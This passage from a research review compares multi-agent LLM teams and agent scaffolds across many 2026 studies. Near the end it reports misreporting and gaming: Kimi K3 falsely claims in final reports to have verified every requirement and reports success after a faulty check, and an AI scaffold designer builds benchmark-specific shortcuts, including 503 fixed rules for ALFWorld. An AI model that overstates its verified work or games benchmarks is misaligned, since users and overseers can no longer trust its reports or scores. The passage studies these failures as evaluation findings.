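|---|---|
| One attempt by one agent | −3.2 |
| Several independent attempts | −5.1 |
| One agent with a matched resource | −1.2 |

The teams did worse on average than even a single attempt. Many did poorly against any baseline, so the usual complaint that weak baselines make teams look better than they are is only part of the problem.

These averages don't describe teams in general. Six of the nine studies set out to examine teams skeptically, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. The audit also includes results from Tran and Kiela, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Their paper accounts for 32 of the 51 wins, and its clearest positive results are at the 100-token limit. The one study whose average favored teams, by two points, compared systems at roughly similar cost without matching them task by task.

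Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Five copies of the model debated for three rounds and got 56.7% right, using about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent attempts used fewer tokens, about 14,000 per question, and got 58.1% right, though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

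Debate also made the model more confident when it was wrong. All five debaters agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent attempts. The content of the messages seemed to matter little, since accuracy fell only from 56.7% to 55.0% when each debater received messages about a different question.

PACE includes a simple model of why discussion can hurt good agents. As in the earlier arithmetic of self-critique, each round corrects a share g of the wrong answers and spoils a share h of the right ones. If the rates stay constant, accuracy moves toward

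g / (g + h)

whatever it was at the start. If a round corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, accuracy moves toward 67%. Agents that start at 50% rise to 55% after one round, but agents that start at 80% fall to 76%. A team can avoid this by accepting changes only when a reliable verifier approves them.

Another possible remedy is to use different models, which should make different mistakes. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between their mistakes fell by 0.175, but the vote improved by only 0.3 points.

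### When agents hold different information

Discussion can't add information if every agent receives the same prompt, but it can if each agent has something the others lack, such as access to a different company's records. PACE's experiment includes a test of this, based on a classic task for groups of people.

Five agents had to choose among four candidates. They all saw the same four criteria, which favored the wrong candidate. Six other criteria favored the right one, but each agent saw only two of these, so the group could find the right answer only by sharing their information.

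| Method with Llama 3.1 8B | Correct (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among 30 separate attempts, each with partial evidence | 1.0 | 23,002 |
| Debate among five agents with partial evidence | 18.2 | 23,604 |
| The same debate, with messages about other questions | 24.8 | 34,819 |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5 | 777 |

Debate did far better than a vote that used almost the same number of tokens. Random guessing would get 25%, and irrelevant messages worked better than real ones, so the gain doesn't seem to come from sharing information. The real messages mostly reinforced mistakes. When an agent and its four peers had all chosen the wrong candidate, the agent changed its answer only 4.4% of the time during a debate, compared with 63.0% when the messages came from other questions. The agents mentioned all of their private criteria on only 6% of the questions.

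Stronger models may share information more readily, though *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) examines cases in which agents fail to help each other even when they lose nothing by helping. The best method in the table was to put all the evidence in one prompt, which used about a thirtieth of the tokens. A team therefore makes sense here only if the evidence can't be combined, for example because a rule keeps two companies' records apart. The agents would also need explicit instructions, or a fixed form to fill in, so that each reports the evidence that only it has.

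### Work that can run in parallel

The strongest evidence for teams comes from tasks that split into independent parts. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It kept the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same. The teams were of four kinds: independent agents whose answers the system combines, agents under a coordinator, agents that exchange messages as equals, and a mixture of the last two.

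The preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gives these results relative to a single agent.

| Task | Change in score relative to one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis, team with a coordinator | +80.8% |
| Web browsing, team of equals | +9.2% |
| Planning in a crafting game, all four kinds of team | −39% to −70% |

These are relative changes, so a gain of 80.8% would raise a score from 30% to 54%. In financial analysis, agents can study different parts of a company at the same time, and a coordinator can combine their findings. In the crafting game, each step depends on the items made in earlier steps, so the agents have to keep telling each other what has changed. These messages use part of a fixed budget, which leaves each agent less for its own work. Teams also did relatively poorly on tasks with many tools, for the same reason. *Towards a science of scaling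 agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), which summarizes an earlier version with 180 configurations, also reported large gains on parallel tasks and losses on sequential ones.

By one measure in the preprint, errors grew 17.2-fold in teams of independent agents but 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator, which could catch some errors before combining the results. This fits Tran and Kiela's finding that the subtask team never did well. Questions whose facts form a chain don't divide into parallel parts.

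A single agent's success rate was the best predictor of whether a team would help. When that rate was above about 45%, adding agents usually made the result worse. On two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, this threshold correctly predicted the effect of a team in 94% of cases. Kim and colleagues call it a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal law.

The rule is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests. The team failed to beat the single agent in 13 of the 18 comparisons that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi took from the same two benchmarks, so never using a team would have been right 72% of the time. Chance also creates part of the pattern, because a team has less room to improve on a single agent that happened to do well in its test, and more room to improve on one that happened to do badly.

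The gain in financial analysis is too large to dismiss in this way. However, the comparison was with one agent working alone, and according to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the limit on the number of steps matched the budgets only approximately. Several independent attempts by the single agent would be a stronger baseline. Anthropic's Research feature also does work that can be divided, but its reported gain has the budget problem described in the first section.

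A team that is no more accurate than a single agent could still be useful if it finishes sooner. For example, four agents can each read a quarter of a set of reports at the same time, instead of one agent reading them all in sequence.

### When the material doesn't fit in one window

A team may have to divide the work if there is more text than one model can read. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, develop a theory of when this pays. If N agents each send a message of m tokens to one coordinator with a context window of W tokens, then

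N · m ≤ W

A coordinator with a window of a million tokens can read fewer than 500 reports of 2,000 tokens each, because its instructions also take up space. A larger team needs layers of coordinators, and each layer loses some information when it summarizes. In this theory, extra layers are useful only for getting around the window limit, so a single coordinator is better if it can read all the reports.

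Shared mistakes reduce the benefit further. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If all three are instead right or wrong together on half of the tasks, the vote is right only 74.2% of the time, and a single agent with three times the budget might do better. Liu, Kong and Pei's theory identifies what to measure, but they tested its predictions in simulations, not with language models, so their results don't show how often real teams outperform a single agent.

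In the closest experiment, Tran and Kiela made the context harder to read without making it too long. They damaged the text of the questions and ran Qwen3-30B with 1,000 thinking tokens, either as one agent or as a sequential team. The single agent was ahead when they replaced 30% of the text's tokens with random ones, but the team was clearly better when they replaced 70%. The team also led when they masked 70% of the tokens, but not when they deleted 70%.

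A more realistic test than random words is a long text in which only a few passages matter, which Tran and Kiela imitated by adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics. The single agent stayed ahead at every level of added text, though by less than with clean text. A team may still be the best way to read several million tokens, but a fair test would let the single agent search those documents, or process them with code, and read only the relevant parts.

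## Do stronger models still gain from added modules?

Strong models now gain little accuracy from a separate planning module on ordinary coding tasks, and they start most repairs without a prompt from the scaffold. Their scores can still differ by more than 20 points between scaffolds, but when researchers have traced the cause, it has often been missing time limits or lost output rather than planning or checking. Modules can still help on long, open-ended tasks, especially when they supply information the model would otherwise miss.

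### METR finds no clear winner

METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, measures models by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an agent is expected to complete half the time. In February 2026, METR checked whether two commercial scaffolds gave models longer time horizons than its own scaffolding did.

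| Scaffold | How it works | Tested with |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Takes one action, reads the result and repeats | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Claude Code | A simple loop that can start other agents to search code or plan, with long instructions and to-do lists | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Triframe | Before each action, an adviser suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions and several raters compare them | GPT-5 |
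| Codex | A simple loop with a more advanced file editor, long instructions and to-do lists | GPT-5 |

METR randomly resampled its results many times to see how much they depended on chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Triframe's lead over Codex isn't statistically significant, but Triframe is the only one of the four scaffolds that plans and rates options before every action. The test therefore suggests that the commercial scaffolds add little on these tasks, but not that modules add little. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe.

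METR gave each model the same token budget in both of its scaffolds, 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly leveled off at 8 million, so METR ran it again with 32 million, which barely changed the time horizon.

Some failures came from features of the scaffolds. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, it had a limited number of queries to a function and used most of them on a script that didn't print the results. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering more help, although the tests had no user to reply. People usually supervise these products and could catch such mistakes, so METR's tests may understate the products' value in daily use.

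### A leaderboard with large differences

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard records the accuracy and cost of models in different scaffolds. In *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed its data on 18 models and found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in accuracy at a given price than the choice of model did. In the strongest cases, switching scaffolds gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost.

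They started with an equation that predicts accuracy, a, from price and benchmark:

log(a / (1 − a)) = c + β · log(price) + γ(benchmark)

The left side of the equation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a one-point gain is harder to achieve. The equation explained about 52% of the variation. Adding a term for each scaffold improved the fit more than adding a term for each model.

This method favors scaffolds over models. Most scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, so each scaffold's term can fit that benchmark closely. Each model has a single term for all benchmarks, even if it is good at programming and poor at browsing. Holding price constant also removes some of the difference between models, because stronger models usually cost more per token.

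The results also depend heavily on one general scaffold, the reference for nearly all comparisons, which makes the model write every action as Python code. If this format suits some models or tasks badly, the specialist scaffolds look better than they are. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and say that their data can't separate the effects of planning, memory or other modules.

By contrast, the choice of model affected scores more than the choice of scaffold on another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites results in which five scaffolds differed by 4.9 points with the same model, while twelve models differed by 16.8 points in the same scaffold.

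### Opus 4.5 in Claude Code

The leaderboard's most striking case is CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In December 2025, the leaderboard team published new scores in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

| Model | CORE-Agent (% correct) | Claude Code (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | Almost 10 points lower |
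| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 |

Opus 4.5's score then rose from 78% to 95% because the team corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed one that was no longer possible. The scaffold therefore accounts for only the first 36 points of the 53-point gain. These runs are also part of the data that Gundlach and colleagues used, so they don't independently confirm the regression.

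The team suggested two explanations but tested neither. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. The first can't fully explain the result, because Sonnet 4, from an earlier generation, also gained 14 points.

### Chance and interface faults

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs to separate the effect of the scaffold from chance. Mini-SWE-agent is a minimal coding agent that has only the command line as a tool and doesn't shorten its history. On the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as running the agent again, while changing the model altered 26%.

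Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of these tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 easier tasks, Claude Code scored 95.1%, about two points above the others, but the difference was not significant. This is strong evidence that a current model can repair software with very little scaffolding.

Scaffolds did differ with some models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds on the larger set of tasks. When a response reached the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Thirty-four OpenCode runs ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. With a higher limit, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though this improvement could be due to chance. With another model, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks.

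*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences with current models on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of difficult command-line tasks.

| Model (% solved) | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 | 49.2 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 | 55.6 (Codex) |

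These scores come from one run on each of 63 tasks, so differences of several points could be chance, but Opus 5 scored 27 points lower in Pi than in OpenHands, which is too large a difference for that. GPT-6 Astra scored lower in DeepSeek Harness than in Pi even though it cost more per task there ($19.94 versus $4.66), so a bigger budget doesn't explain its results.

Li and colleagues read some of the runs and found that much depended on how the scaffold reported errors. Pi sets no time limit on commands unless the model asks for one, and 34 runs froze on a command that never finished. In one image-editing task, Kimi K3 made the same mistake in two scaffolds. In openJiuwen, the command timed out after five minutes, and the model found the mistake and completed the task, while in Pi the model waited until the 40-minute limit and failed.

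GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in Pi, which may be one reason it did so well there. The team did not isolate the cause of Opus 5's fall. A time limit is neither a planner nor a verifier, but a comparison of whole scaffolds would combine its effect with theirs.

### Models trained inside a scaffold

If a developer trains a model in its own scaffold, the model may learn that scaffold's tools and conventions. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that this could explain Claude Code's strong results with Claude models.

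There is good evidence that training with one scaffold can affect how open models perform in others. In *DCAS* (2026), Liu and Han report that models fine-tuned on runs from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another, while untuned models varied far less. *CoTrace* (2026) describes a model and scaffold developed together. On SWE-bench Lite, the model solved 34.7% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent before fine-tuning and 24.7% after. In the scaffold developed with it, the fine-tuned model solved 35.0%.

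The scaffold also affects how much a model learns. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on household tasks in scaffolds that gave it low, medium or high support. The model solved 23.1% of test tasks with low support, 33.7% with medium and 63.1% with high, each time in the scaffold where it had trained.

Commercial models don't consistently perform better in their developers' own scaffolds. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code was the best scaffold for Opus 5 on two of three benchmarks, but OpenHands beat it by eight points on the third. Codex was not the best scaffold for GPT-6 Astra on any benchmark. Training may still have contributed to Opus 4.5's jump on CORE-Bench, but nobody outside Anthropic has the information needed to test this.

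### Little room to improve

Scaffolds sometimes differ little in their results because the model already solves nearly every task. On *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved 96% to 98% of tasks in each of three scaffolds, so no module could have added more than about four points. Inkling, a weaker model, solved between 84.1% and 91.6%, depending on the scaffold.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with the more elaborate OpenCode on bug repair and on a harder task, ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild a whole program from scratch. On bug repair, OpenCode's lead shrank from 6.0 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. On ProgramBench, only the strongest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. Weak models may be unable to use a complicated scaffold on such a hard task, where strong models still have plenty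 of room to improve.

But limited room for improvement doesn't explain every small difference between scaffolds. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 on long AI research tasks and found that the best score from three runs differed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds. Strong models can also show large differences. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long tasks in several languages, Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1's score varied by less than one point.

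### Modules switched on and off

Tests that change one module at a time avoid most of these problems. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the same loop and switched planning on or off. With planning on, the model writes a plan at the start and can update it, and the planner adds the latest version to every prompt. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified.

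| Model | Success without planning (%) | Success with planning (%) | Cost per task without | Cost per task with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6 | 25.2 | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6 | 44.0 | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8 | 65.8 | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0 | 68.6 | $4.65 | $3.14 |

Planning raised accuracy only for the smallest model, which often stopped before editing any code when it had no plan. But four attempts without a plan would have cost about as much as one with a plan, and Fan and colleagues did not test how well four attempts would do. For the two strongest models, planning cut costs by about 30% and slightly lowered accuracy, by amounts that could be chance. Most of the saving came from repeating fewer checks after editing the code. The planner was still useful for the 550-billion-parameter model because it lowered the cost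 per solved task from $4.88 to $3.54.

Removing all file and search tools and leaving only the command line raised the largest Nemotron's score from 65.8% to 69.4% and halved its cost. The same change lowered Mistral's score from 68.6% to 45.4%, although the two models scored about the same with the full set of tools. Even a strong model therefore needs to be skilled with the command line to work well in a minimal agent.

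Shortening the history helped most when the context window was small. It raised success by an average of 36 points with a window of 32,000 tokens, but by less than three points with 128,000 tokens. Without it, many runs with the small window ran out of space.

Hu and colleagues found larger gains from modules on ProgramBench. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9% in mini-SWE-agent. File tools added 4.6 points and specialist agents added 5.9. A planner added little, and shortening the history lowered the score by 4.9 points. With all the modules together, the model scored 50.3% and used 16% more prompt tokens and 38% more output tokens.

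The specialist agents studied the original program's behavior and compared its output with the new version's, which gave the main agent information it might not have collected on its own. When rebuilding jq, a data-processing program, the agent without modules ran the original 133 times and passed 24.7% of the tests. With all the modules, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68.2%. But Hu and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning mode and gave the agent without modules no extra budget, so the gain may be smaller in normal use.

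### Scaffolds designed by AI

An AI system can also redesign a scaffold by reading an agent's runs, editing the instructions or code, and testing the new version. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared five rounds of this redesign with five ordinary attempts per task, using Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Method (average % solved) | No tests available | Tests available, any of five attempts |
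|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, five separate attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Scaffold redesigned over five rounds | 67.4 | 79.0 |

Without tests, a single attempt with the original scaffold solved 68.2% of tasks, so the redesign gave no gain in that setting. Repeated sampling was a better use of the same budget with or without tests.

Redesigning the scaffold did better in long games with unfamiliar rules and frequent feedback. With matched budgets, it scored 80% higher on ARC-AGI-3 and 11% higher on the games in EdgeBench than repeatedly revising attempts in a fixed scaffold.

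Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divided the gain from redesign into three parts:

gain = O + T + G

Across 21 significant gains, disabling shortcuts that fit only the benchmark removed an average of 54% of the gain (O). Giving the original scaffold as much compute as the new one reproduced another 14% (T). The remainder (G) means that at most about a third of the gain came from a generally better design.

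In an extreme case, an AI designer rewrote the scaffold around a tiny model to include 503 lines of fixed rules for the game ALFWorld. The new scaffold solved every task in the set used for the redesign without calling the model. With Opus 4.8, redesign raised a mathematics score by 48.6 points, but the whole gain came from shortcuts, and the score on SWE-bench Verified did not improve.

A real improvement from a scaffold may not last. The scaffolds in *VERSE* (2026) still helped when the same model worked in other programming languages, but mostly stopped helping when the model changed. A company that replaces its model every few months would have to pay to redesign the scaffold each time.

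### Planning and checking inside the model

Liu and Han's results weakly suggest that a model's own reasoning can do some of what a scaffold does. When they turned off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode, whose longer instructions and extra tools may have made up for the loss. The result comes from one model on 45 tasks, so the 11-point drop is only five tasks. Starace's 28-point gain for Opus 4.7 on GAIA was also measured with reasoning off.

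Training can teach a model to do what a scaffold does only if the model has enough capacity. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) trained models to imitate runs from a scaffold that combined several attempts at competition mathematics problems. The scaffold made 85 calls to a 1.7-billion-parameter model and scored 43.6%. A model of the same size trained to imitate the scaffold in one run scored about 36%, while a 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap.

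Gai and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this, using the problem of finding a route through a network. Checking whether two points are directly linked is easy, but finding a whole route can take many such checks. A scaffold can keep a list of the points it has visited and call the model again to check each new link. Under a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, a model with a fixed number of layers and only a short chain of reasoning can't solve every route-finding problem by itself. In a separate arithmetic experiment, models with longer reasoning matched and then beat a scaffold around a model with shorter reasoning. This may be why models that reason at length now need less help.

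Current agents already handle most ordinary repairs themselves. Li and colleagues examined 192 responses to errors in Terminal-Bench 4 runs and found that the model started 180 of them without a prompt from the scaffold. Most often, the model diagnosed the problem or made a specific fix, which worked in 116 of 133 cases.

Final checks are much less reliable. Kimi K3 failed 45 of the 63 tasks in openJiuwen, and in 35 of those it stated in its final report that it had verified every requirement. The scaffold routinely prompted it to check its work again before finishing, but this prompt didn't decide the outcome in any of the matched runs that the team read.

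In one task, Kimi K3 had to design a game console whose video output matched a reference image that it couldn't see. It built its own model of the console and got a perfect match between the model's output and its design's output, but only because it compared different frames. When openJiuwen prompted it to check again, it spent seven more turns on the same faulty comparison and reported success. The grader, which had the reference image, found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.
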